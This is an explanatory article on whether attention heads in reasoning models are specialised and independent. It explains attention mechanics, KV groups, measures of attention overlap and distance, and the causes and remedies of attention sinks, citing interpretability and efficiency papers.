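# Are attention heads in reasoning models specialised and independent? What token-level attention analyses show

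## What is an attention head, and what would make heads specialised or independent?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. It brings information from earlier in a text to the position the model is processing. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 32 heads in each, according to *BOSCH* (2026), a paper on choosing heads that can work with only nearby text. All 1,152 heads run for every token the model writes.

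*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, remarked that individual attention heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". That remark was based on inspecting some attention patterns in a translation model, not on an experiment. *Less Is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write a long text (the reasoning trace) before they give a final answer. It found that the heads of these models largely favour the same tokens, and it disputes the common assumption that heads have separate roles and so need separate sets of tokens. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasises that heads in one layer differ sharply in function even though they receive the same input. Whether the two findings conflict depends on what "specialised" and "independent" mean, which depends on what a head computes.

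### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads move information between token positions, then a feed-forward network processes each position separately.

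Each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. In large models it can hold tens of thousands of numbers at each position, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other.

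After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Qwen3-8B repeats this about 15,000 times for a typical problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

### One head, step by step

Take a head at the newest position, t. Write x_t for the residual stream there and x_i for the stream at position i, which is either an earlier position or t itself. The head has three matrices, learned in training and fixed afterwards, and with them it computes a query for the newest position and a key and a value for every position:

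q_t = W_Q x_t,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

Loosely, the query encodes what the newest position needs, a key encodes what a position has to offer, and a value is what that position hands over. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number, then add up), which is large when the two point the same way. It divides the result by the square root of d, the length of the key:

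s_i = (q_t · k_i) / √d

The division keeps the scores from growing large when the keys are long. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the next step, the softmax, with gradients too small to learn from.

Next comes the causal mask. In training the model processes a whole text at once, and the mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that no position can draw on what follows it. During generation there is nothing later to hide. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one:

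a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a head can attend to only two tokens and their scores differ by about 0.85, the weights are about 0.7 and 0.3. The weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to the head. This is one reason many heads place a lot of weight on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives heavy attention whatever its content.

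Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream:

r_t = Σ_i a_i v_i,  x_t ← x_t + W_O r_t

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently, joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix can be split into one block per head, which makes the layer's output the sum of the heads' contributions.

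### Where a head looks and what it passes on

Researchers say that a head "looks at" or "attends to" a token when the token's weight is high. The queries and keys alone settle this. What the head passes on depends on the value matrix and the output matrix, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable. A small example makes the consequence plain. Two heads, A and B, both give weight 0.7 to one token and 0.3 to another. Head A has the values (1, 0) and (0, 0) for these tokens, head B has (0, 2) and (0, 1). Their weighted sums are:

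Head A: 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0) = (0.7, 0)

Head B: 0.7 × (0, 2) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.7)

The two heads would look identical in a plot of their attention weights, but they carry different information, in directions that do not overlap. Head A takes nothing from the second token, even though it gives that token a weight of 0.3. Conversely, if a head's values for the two tokens are equal, its output stays the same however it splits its weight between them.

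Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector partly fixes this, because it gives the size of the vector that moves from each position. Elhage and colleagues plot their heads this way. The figures become 0.7 and 0 for head A, and 1.4 and 0.3 for head B. This measures how much moves but not in which direction, so it would not distinguish two heads that carry equal amounts of different things. Many recent models also have a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that scales each head's result before it enters the sum. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, that gating does not change the read that comes before it. A head with such a gate can therefore place a weight of 0.7 on a token and contribute almost nothing.

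Where information moves and what information moves are separable in the mathematics, but they may be linked in a trained model. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of research notes from the AI company Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such a link. The units of attention behaviour they found were easier to interpret when their method learned content and movement together than when it fixed the content first and fitted the movement afterwards. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. If the link is real, attention weights are some guide to content, but only a statistical one.

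### The KV cache and KV groups

Each new token needs a new query, but the keys and values of past tokens do not change. The model therefore stores them in the KV cache, and every head reads from this cache at every step. Each token adds 2 (a key and a value) × layers × stored heads per layer × length of a key × bytes per number. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and stores 8 key-value heads per layer, with keys of length 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 144 KiB per token, or 4.5 GiB for a trace of 32,768 tokens. If each of the 32 heads in a layer had its own keys and values, the cache for that trace would take 18 GiB.

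The saving comes from grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed because loading the cache from memory at every step slows generation badly. Each head keeps its own queries, but the heads are divided into sets, called KV groups, that each share one key and one value per token. In Qwen3-8B, each KV group has four query heads. Ainslie and colleagues converted an existing model, T5 XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices of the heads within each group and then training it for a further 5% of its original training steps. On a mix of summarisation, translation and question answering, the original model took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average. With eight groups it took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, and with all heads in one group it took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6.

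This is weak evidence on whether heads are specialised and independent. The eight-group version gave reasonable results even before the extra training, so the keys and values of different heads must have had enough in common for their average to replace them. However, the tasks involved no long reasoning, and T5 has an older design than today's reasoning models.

Query heads in one KV group are by design not independent, because they score the same keys and mix the same values. A token whose key is large in a direction that their queries share will rank high for all of them. Heads A and B of the example could not belong to one group, because identical attention weights within a group produce identical weighted sums. Only the output matrix can distinguish heads in a group that have identical weights. The equations in *TransMLA* (2025), a paper on converting grouped models to another design,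 show a separate block of that matrix acting on each query head, so two heads with the same attention weights and values can still write different things to the residual stream.

Some models go further and make all heads use the same selection of tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report, describes a small scoring component, the indexer, that selects past tokens for each new one, and a single compressed key-value entry per token that all query heads share. The heads then compute attention over the selected tokens only (*HISA*, 2026). Raschka's online catalogue, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists several large models from the autumn of 2026 that use a variant of this scheme, including Tencent's Hy4 and a trillion-parameter model from Mistral. Both select 2,048 tokens at a time and reuse selections across layers. Finding that the heads of such a model draw on the same tokens would only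 confirm how the model was designed.

*ArchSpace* (2026) gives a Qwen3.5 configuration in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Those layers have no attention weights over individual tokens, so only every fourth layer has heads of the kind described here. In the OLMo3 configuration from the same source, three of every four layers can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so their focus on recent text is partly a result of the design.

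### What "specialised" and "independent" can mean

A head is specialised *in its pattern* if its attention weights follow a rule that can be stated, such as "always attend to the previous token". It is specialised *in its function* if its output contributes to the model's prediction in a particular way. Attention weights alone don't establish a function. In a common test called activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ just enough to change the right answer, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and measure how far the model's preference for the first prompt's right answer falls. Tan and colleagues, in *HydraHead*, first used a simpler measure, each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct answer in a long-text retrieval task. They found that a few heads in a layer contributed a good deal and many contributed almost nothing.

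Independence has at least three senses. Heads are independent *in architecture* if none takes another's output as its input and they share no parts. Heads in the same layer don't take each other's outputs as input, but those in the same KV group do share parts. Heads in different layers aren't independent even in their inputs, because later heads compute their queries, keys and values from a stream that earlier heads have written to. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example in a two-layer model. An induction head in the second layer locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This head has a recognisable pattern and a definite function, but it works only because a head in the first layer has already marked each position with the token before it.

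Heads are independent *in the tokens they select* if knowing which tokens one head weighs most reveals little about which tokens another weighs most. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of independence. Heads are independent *in their effect* if one head's contribution to the answer does not depend on what the others do. Head outputs are added together within a layer, but this does not guarantee independent effects, because later layers respond to the sum non-linearly and two heads may supply the same information. Researchers usually study effects by ablation, which means disabling a head and measuring how the model's output changes.

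These properties need not occur together. Heads A and B attend most to the same tokens but do different work. Two heads can also do the same work while attending most to different tokens. For example, one may fetch the value of x from the line where the model derived it, and the other from a line where the model repeated it. The overlap that Yang and colleagues report therefore counts against the view that each head needs its own set of tokens, but not, by itself, against specialised functions. They say that their method "does not assume identical head behavior".

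### Why the answer matters

Attention heads are a convenient unit for explaining what a model does because there are few enough to list and researchers can switch each one off. But this is of little use if the model's real units are not individual heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained an approximation of attention layers in an 18-layer model, using 100,000 learned features that could each draw on several heads. When they tied every feature to a single head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They take this as moderate evidence that models spread one behaviour over several heads.

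Whether heads are specialised also affects how to speed up reasoning models. Yang and colleagues report that a model with eight billion parameters took over 20 minutes on one workstation graphics card to write 32,768 tokens for a single AIME problem, with every step reading the whole cache. Sparse attention reduces this work by reading only a subset of past tokens, but the right way to choose them depends on the heads. If the heads attend to the same tokens, one selection can serve them all. A shared selection also reduces memory traffic within a KV group, where the hardware must otherwise load every token that any head selected. Yang and colleagues reached speedups of up to 1.6 times this way. *HydraHead*, by Tan and colleagues, instead relies on differences between heads. It keeps full attention for the heads that matter most for retrieval and gives the rest a more efficient mechanism with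 a fixed-size memory. With seven of these fixed-memory heads for every full-attention head, the model matched the long-text performance of a design that mixes whole layers at three to one. A wrong assumption about the heads is damaging in long reasoning, because a model that drops a token it needs carries the error through thousands of later steps.

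## How is attention measured over thousands of generated tokens?

Claims about which tokens the heads share depend on the heads' attention weights, which the software that runs language models does not normally save. For one head and one text, the weights form a triangular table. The entry A[t, i] is the weight that position t gives to token i. Row t shows how the head divided its attention when the model processed position t, so it sums to one. Column i shows how much weight token i received from each later position.

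Each head's attention over a text of n tokens is a table of n × n entries. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a reasoning model with 48 layers and 1,920 heads, whose traces averaged 4,208 tokens. At two bytes per entry, the tables for one trace of that length take up about 68 GB. For a trace of 20,000 tokens, they take up about 1.5 TB, or about 770 GB without the half that the causal mask sets to zero.

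### Getting the weights out of the model

Generation does not need the table. A head's result is a weighted sum, so a program can process the keys and values in blocks, keep running totals of exp(s_i) and exp(s_i) v_i, and divide the second total by the first at the end. FlashAttention is the best-known kernel (a program for the graphics chip) that works this way. It processes each block in the chip's small, fast memory and never writes the weights out. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, explains that all the library's implementations do the same computation. The basic one builds the full matrix in memory, and the optimised ones rearrange the arithmetic.

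Researchers often let the model write its answer with a fast kernel, then feed the prompt and answer back in together, using a slower implementation that returns the attention weights. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, each token's weights are the same as during generation, apart from rounding. This holds only if the model generated with full attention. If it used sparse attention, the rerun gives weights that the model never had. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, reran answers this way. When they needed weights for every answer in a training run, they kept those from only five layers, evenly spaced in the middle third of the network.

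In *EPIKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026), the slow pass ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB graphics card, while FlashAttention could handle 65,536. This is consistent with the calculated size of the attention tables, which is 137 GB (1,024 heads × 8,192² entries × 2 bytes). Reducing each layer's tables to a few statistics before computing the next layer saves memory, but a single layer of the model that Bogdan and colleagues used still needs 32 GB at 20,000 tokens.

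Recording single steps takes far less memory, because the newest token has only one row of attention weights per head. For all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B at 20,000 tokens, the rows take up 46 MB. Kolawole and Smith found that, with one request at a time, a step that returned the weights took no longer than a FlashAttention step up to 8,192 stored tokens, and a quarter longer at 16,384. Yang and colleagues plot the top-k sets of the 32 heads in layer 4 of Qwen3-8B at steps 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 of an AIME problem. However, four steps can easily miss a head that matters only when the model goes back to check an earlier result.

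Researchers can also recompute a few attention rows on demand. Kolawole and Smith's own method stores one layer's hidden states for the last eight tokens, derives the queries from them, and compares these queries with the stored keys once every 128 steps.

Much interpretability research avoids the problem by using short texts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calls full interpretability work at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge. Li and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with short solutions, so the patterns they found may not hold in a 20,000-token trace.

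### Attention recall

Attention recall is the share of a head's weight that falls on a chosen set of tokens, S:

recall(S) = Σ_{i in S} A[t, i]

Yang and colleagues use recall to judge sparse attention and regard high recall as necessary for keeping a model accurate. High recall is not sufficient, however, because when a head attends only to the tokens in S, the softmax rescales their weights to sum to one, and the head's output then depends on the value vectors.

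Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Four tokens have weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and their values are the single numbers 4, −2, 1 and 2.7. With all four tokens, the head's output is 2.15. The best recall that two tokens can reach is 0.7, and two pairs reach it:

Tokens 1 and 4: (0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2.7) / 0.7 = 3.07

Tokens 3 and 4: (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.7) / 0.7 = 2.21

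The second pair almost reproduces the full output, and the first is far off. Tokens 2 and 4 have a recall of only 0.6, yet their output of 1.92 is also closer to the full output than the first pair's. In Mirzanejad's toy model, the first pair changes the next-token prediction 133 times as much as the second, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Better scores for single tokens would not help here, because when Mirzanejad ranked the tokens by the exact change in the prediction from deleting each one alone, the top two were tokens 4 and 1, which are the first pair.

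Attention sinks can also inflate recall. If a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token, every set that contains this token has a recall of at least 0.6. Yang and colleagues reserve four tokens as sinks in all their experiments, so part of the recall they report for their method may come from those four.

### Top-k overlap and the chance baseline

To compare two heads, g and h, at one step, take the top-k set of each, T_g and T_h, and count the tokens they have in common:

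overlap(g, h) = |T_g ∩ T_h| / k

Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose that two heads each pick 4,096 of 20,000 tokens at random. Any token in the first set then has a probability of 4,096 / 20,000 of being in the second, so on average the heads share

4,096 × 4,096 / 20,000 ≈ 839 tokens, or 20 per cent.

Now suppose that both heads must include the latest 1,024 tokens and pick the other 3,072 at random from the 18,976 that remain. They share

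1,024 + 3,072 × 3,072 / 18,976 ≈ 1,520 tokens, or 37 per cent.

An overlap of 37 per cent would therefore be no evidence of anything beyond a common preference for recent text.

With k fixed at 4,096, the overlap expected by chance also falls as the trace grows, from 41 per cent at step 10,000 to 16 per cent at step 25,000, so two heads that select tokens at random would seem to diverge. The pictures by Yang and colleagues cover this range and outline the regions where many heads overlap, but they don't give the overlap expected by chance. Chance alone can't explain a token that all 32 heads of a layer select, since the probability of that at step 20,000 is about 1 in 10²². But a shared bias towards recent tokens can explain it if the token is recent, and so can a shared attention sink.

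A baseline can also come from the data. Li and colleagues compared the tokens that two groups of heads attended to most. These peaks coincided 61 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent when one group's peaks were placed at random. This baseline is better than none, but it removes every effect of position at once, so the peaks of two groups that merely favoured early tokens would still coincide more often than random placement would produce. A stricter test would shuffle peaks only among tokens at similar distances.

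Another problem with top-k sets is that they record rank and ignore weight. Two heads might each give 0.97 of their weight to three tokens and spread the other 0.03 thinly over everything else. With k = 4,096, the remaining 4,093 tokens in each set would have an average weight below 0.00001. The three heavily weighted tokens could be completely different for each head, and the sets could still overlap by 99.9 per cent.

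Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, a paper on faster processing of long prompts, used a measure that takes the attention weights into account. They took the top 1,024 tokens of one head and added up the weight that another head gave them. For the two heads just described, a measure of this kind would give at most 0.03. The score depends on which head supplies the tokens, because a head with all its weight on a few tokens is easier to cover than one that spreads its weight widely. Wang and colleagues found that heads differ a good deal in how widely they spread their weight, which a comparison of top-k sets of equal size would not reveal. Like ordinary recall, the measure gives a high score to two heads with the same attention sink, even if they have nothing else in common.

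### Mean backward distance

How far back does a head look? Li and colleagues answer with an average over the set R of generated positions, in which each distance counts in proportion to its weight:

d = (1/|R|) Σ_{t in R} Σ_i A[t, i] (t − i)

They sort all heads by d and call, for example, the lowest 30 per cent local and the highest 30 per cent global.

The average misleads when a head has an attention sink. Consider a head at position 1,000 that gives 0.6 of its weight to token 1 and 0.4 to the previous token. Its mean distance is

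0.6 × 999 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 600.

The head counts as long-range by this measure, even though it gives no weight to any token near 600 positions back. If token 1 is a sink, the only content the head reads is the previous token. The mean distance also grows with the length of the text, reaching about 6,000 at position 10,000 even though the head's behaviour hasn't changed. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights reduces the mean distance to 1 in both cases.

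A histogram avoids reducing the distances to one number. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training models for long texts, divides distances into 32 equal intervals and computes each head's attention in each interval. For the head in the example, all the weight would fall into the two end intervals. A histogram doesn't remove the sink, however. *ACC* ranks heads by their attention in the farthest quarter of the intervals, which includes the first token for positions near the end of the text. This matters less in *ACC* than it would elsewhere because the paper measures changes between two versions of a model, so a sink that is the same in both cancels out.

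### Attention received, and kurtosis

The measures so far work along the rows of the table. Reading down a column instead gives the average attention that token i receives from later positions:

received(i) = average of A[t, i] over later positions t

Studies differ in which later positions they count. Li and colleagues count only those within a fixed range after the token. Bogdan and colleagues measure attention between sentences and count only pairs at least four sentences apart. *ATTNPO* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, counts only the tokens of the final answer. A result that the model used heavily halfway through its reasoning and never again could therefore score high on one measure and near zero on another.

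This measure depends on a token's position even if the head ignores content. If a head spreads its weight evenly over every token it can see, position t gives each of those tokens a weight of 1/t. In a text of 4,000 tokens, token 100 then receives an average weight of about 0.00095 from the positions that can see it, and token 3,000 receives about 0.00029. The early token seems about three times as important, even though the head has no preference between them, because later positions divide their weight among more tokens.

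Bogdan and colleagues describe this dilution and a second bias in the opposite direction, which arises because heads tend to favour nearby text and a late sentence has only nearby sentences after it. They see no reason for the two biases to cancel. They left out close pairs but made no other correction. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position had produced their findings.

Once every sentence has a score, one can ask whether a head concentrates on a few of them. Bogdan and colleagues use kurtosis, which is large when a few values lie far from the rest. If f_i is the attention that sentence i receives and m is the mean of these scores, then

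kurtosis = average of (f_i − m)⁴ / (average of (f_i − m)²)²

Kurtosis raises each value's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so extreme values dominate. If one sentence in 100 receives all the attention, the kurtosis is about 98. It falls to about 8 if ten sentences share the attention equally, and to 1 if fifty do. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts 3 before reporting the result. Bogdan and colleagues called heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads".

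Kurtosis does not change when all of a head's scores are multiplied by 100, so a head that sends 1 per cent of its weight to distant sentences can have a kurtosis as high as one that sends 90 per cent. Its maximum also rises with the number of sentences. A single spike gives about 98 in a trace of 100 sentences and about 198 in a trace of 200. Kurtosis also does not identify which sentence stands out, so an attention sink within the measured text would raise it just as a key step in the argument would.

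Concentration in a column also differs from concentration in a row. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measures concentration in a row by counting how many tokens are needed to collect 75 per cent of the last position's attention, and by entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight. A head that attends only to the previous token is as concentrated as possible by both measures, because one token holds all the attention in each row. But every token receives the same total attention, so no column stands out.

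### What averages hide

A long trace produces too many attention weights to inspect individually, and nearly every published figure is an average of some kind. Averaging over heads is the most obvious problem for a study of specialisation. If one of a layer's 32 heads gives a token 0.8 of its weight and the others give it none, the layer's average weight on that token is 0.025. If one head attends only to token 5 and another only to token 500, their average is split evenly between the two tokens, though neither head splits its attention.

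The choice of which layers to sample matters as much as the averaging. In the main model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, receiver heads were more common in late layers, so a sample from the middle third would miss many of them. They found no such trend in a second model, based on Llama. *ACC* analyses only the three layers where attention changed most in each task. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it gives little information about the size of the effect in the whole model.

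An average over time mostly reflects what a head does most often. If a head attends to the first token for 99 steps out of 100 and retrieves a number from far back on the hundredth, its averages will be close to those of a head that only attends to the first token. Early steps can similarly distort a running average. Yang and colleagues plot recall as an average from the start of generation, with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. Until the text is longer than that, every token fits and recall is 1 by construction. At step 32,000, those early steps still make up about an eighth of the steps averaged, so a plotted value of 0.75 would mean an average of about 0.71 over the steps where the method had to leave tokens out.

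Averaging attention over sentences can hide a single precise lookup. The sentences in the traces of Bogdan and colleagues have about 29 tokens each, so the average between two sentences covers about 840 token pairs. If one token puts 0.9 of its attention on a digit in an earlier sentence and every other pair has zero weight, the average is about 0.001. A weight of 0.001 on every pair gives the same average.

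## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

Attention sinks inflate recall and distort distances, so any comparison between heads depends on how common the sinks are. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention, averaged over the layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. If attention were split evenly over 4,096 tokens, the first token would receive 0.02 per cent.

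Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These make up 46 per cent of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent of the 5,120 in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent of the 16,128 in the 405-billion model. Most heads in the largest model therefore put most of their attention on the same token, a marker that opens the text and has no content of its own.

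Researchers described the pattern as early as 2019. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" while looking for a way to process endless text with a cache of fixed size. Keeping only the latest tokens worked until the first tokens dropped out of the cache, when the models' predictions deteriorated. With the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. The damage from dropping the first tokens varied widely between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

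The softmax explains why losing a meaningless token can do so much harm. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9, removing that token multiplies every other weight by ten. The head, which had taken almost nothing from the recent text, now adds a large mixture of it to the residual stream. StreamingLLM, the remedy from Xiao and colleagues, always keeps the first four tokens, as does the method from Yang and colleagues.

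### Weights that must sum to one

Xiao and colleagues argue that the sink arises because a head's weights must sum to one, so the head learns to put unneeded weight where it does no harm. The first token is the natural choice because every later position can attend to it.

If this is right, giving heads another outlet should make the first token dispensable. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters to find out. One was standard. The second used a variant of the softmax, which Evan Miller had proposed, with an extra 1 in the denominator:

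a_i = exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

These weights can all be close to zero. The formula is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero. The third model had a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. With only the placeholder and recent tokens in the cache, it reached a perplexity of 18.01, and keeping more of the opening tokens did not improve the result. The second model had a perplexity of 19.90 with only its zero token and recent tokens, and it needed more of the opening tokens to reach 18.01.

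The second model may have partly failed because its extra token always has a score of 0. For that token to take 90 per cent of the weight against 1,000 real tokens, their scores must average about −9, and a head must produce scores that low whenever no real token is relevant. A learned token can acquire a key that scores high, so the other scores don't need to be as low.

The sum constraint is not enough to produce a sink, though. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective. This shows that a softmax model can do without a sink, but their models had about one million parameters, so it is weak evidence about large models.

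### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues argue that heads benefit from reading nothing because sinks protect a model from over-mixing. After many layers of mixing, or in a very long text, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model loses information about individual tokens.

Their mathematical argument follows the paths by which a change in one token can affect another. A path goes from token to token, one layer at a time, and its strength depends on the product of the attention weights along it. They prove an upper bound on a token's influence that sums these products over all paths. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, only 0.1 remains for all the others, so every path through that head from any other token is weak. The bound doesn't account for the fact that changing a token can also change the attention weights.

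To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" with "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the opening marker. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, as in the Llama figures, and in models trained on longer texts. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens, split into texts of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with 128-token texts and were much more common with longer ones, while all the models reached similar losses.

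The Gemma test is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to rely on its marker breaks without it. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from a small model that had always seen it, the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread of a changed word's effect could therefore be a symptom of general failure. The effect of text length also fits the simpler explanation, since a longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head. But the two accounts are compatible, because the softmax explains why unused weight has to go somewhere, and avoiding over-mixing is a reason for a head to leave its weight unused.

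### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Neither account says how a head recognises the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked this out for the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector b, the query bias, to every query, so part of each score does not depend on the position that is reading:

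(W_Q x_t + b) · k_i = (W_Q x_t) · k_i + b · k_i

The last term raises or lowers token i's attention score by the same amount for all later positions. In most deep layers, it is far larger for the first token than for any other. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and the feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with very large values in a few coordinates. The key matrices of later heads map those coordinates to a key that points in the same direction as the bias.

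Ran-Milo and colleagues checked each step by intervening in the model on 300 short texts. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token an average weight of 0.563. Setting the query bias to zero reduced this to 0.251, and giving position 1 the position vector of position 2 reduced it to 0.017. Erasing the identity of the first token made almost no difference (0.561), which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' line-break experiment. Deleting the three columns of the key matrices that act on the enormous coordinates reduced the weight to 0.367, whereas deleting three random columns changed nothing.

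The intervention on the bias left almost half of the sink in place, so the bias can't be the only cause even in GPT-2. Many newer models lack a query bias or mark positions differently, yet still have sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits.

### Large activations and small value vectors

The enormous coordinates in GPT-2 are an example of massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. They often accompany sinks, but the two can occur separately. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser, removed the massive activations but left the sinks. Qiu and colleagues also separated the two by putting a gate on the value vectors. The largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still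 received 29.7 per cent of the attention.

A sink's effect on a head's output depends on the sink's value vector. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is the shortest in the text and the apostrophe's is the longest. The head therefore writes a large update right after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere.

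A high attention weight on a short value vector can also hide a head's useful work. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to another token, whose value vector has length 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, and the other token contributes one of length 1. The head looks idle in a plot of attention weights, though almost all of its output comes from the other token.

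The sink's contribution to a head's output is nearly constant. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker, that marker's key and value in a given head are always the same. A head that puts all its weight there adds the same vector at every step. Later layers may still depend on that vector, which is one reason removing an apparently idle head can harm the model.

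### Designs that remove or replace the sink

Qiu and colleagues gave each head a direct way to write nothing by scaling its result with a gate. The model computes the gate's values, which lie between 0 and 1, from the residual stream at the newest position. They compared several versions in 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

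| Design | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| Separate gate values for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| Same gate values for all heads in a layer | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |
| Separate gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1 |

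The second and third rows are relevant to whether heads are independent. Much of the sink remained when the heads in a layer shared gate values, but it almost disappeared when each head had its own. This is probably because heads need to switch off at different moments, which would be unnecessary if they all did the same work.

The last row suggests that the loss of the sink doesn't explain the whole improvement. A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact, yet it brought nearly half of the gain in perplexity and more than half of the gain on MMLU. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the extra non-linearity between the value and output matrices. The sink also seemed to do little harm at ordinary lengths. In smaller models adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens, the gated version scored 79.8 at that length on RULER, a long-text benchmark, and the ungated version scored 79.5. But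 when the researchers extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated version scored 58.8 and the ungated version 31.7.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from 2026, uses gates of this kind. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of its 93 layers compute gated attention over the whole text, and the other 69 use a linear mechanism with a fixed-size state. They point out that Kimi K3's technical report includes benchmark scores up to a million tokens but no measurement of sinks, so it is unknown whether the gates had the same effect in that model. In their tiny models, gating did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks.

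The learned placeholder of Xiao and colleagues became the new sink. Heads throughout the model attended strongly to it and less to the other opening tokens. Accuracy hardly changed on ARC, a set of school science questions. It was 19.6 per cent with the placeholder and 18.6 without it on the harder version, and 45.6 and 45.2 on the easier one. Models of 160 million parameters do poorly on such tests anyway, so the scores could not have shown much harm or benefit.

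### Is a sink-dominated head idle?

Some heads attend to the sink on some kinds of text but not on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which attends to the sink on Wikipedia articles and becomes active on computer code. Setting its output to zero clearly worsened the model's predictions on code. Researchers who tested this head only on encyclopaedia text would have concluded that it was useless.

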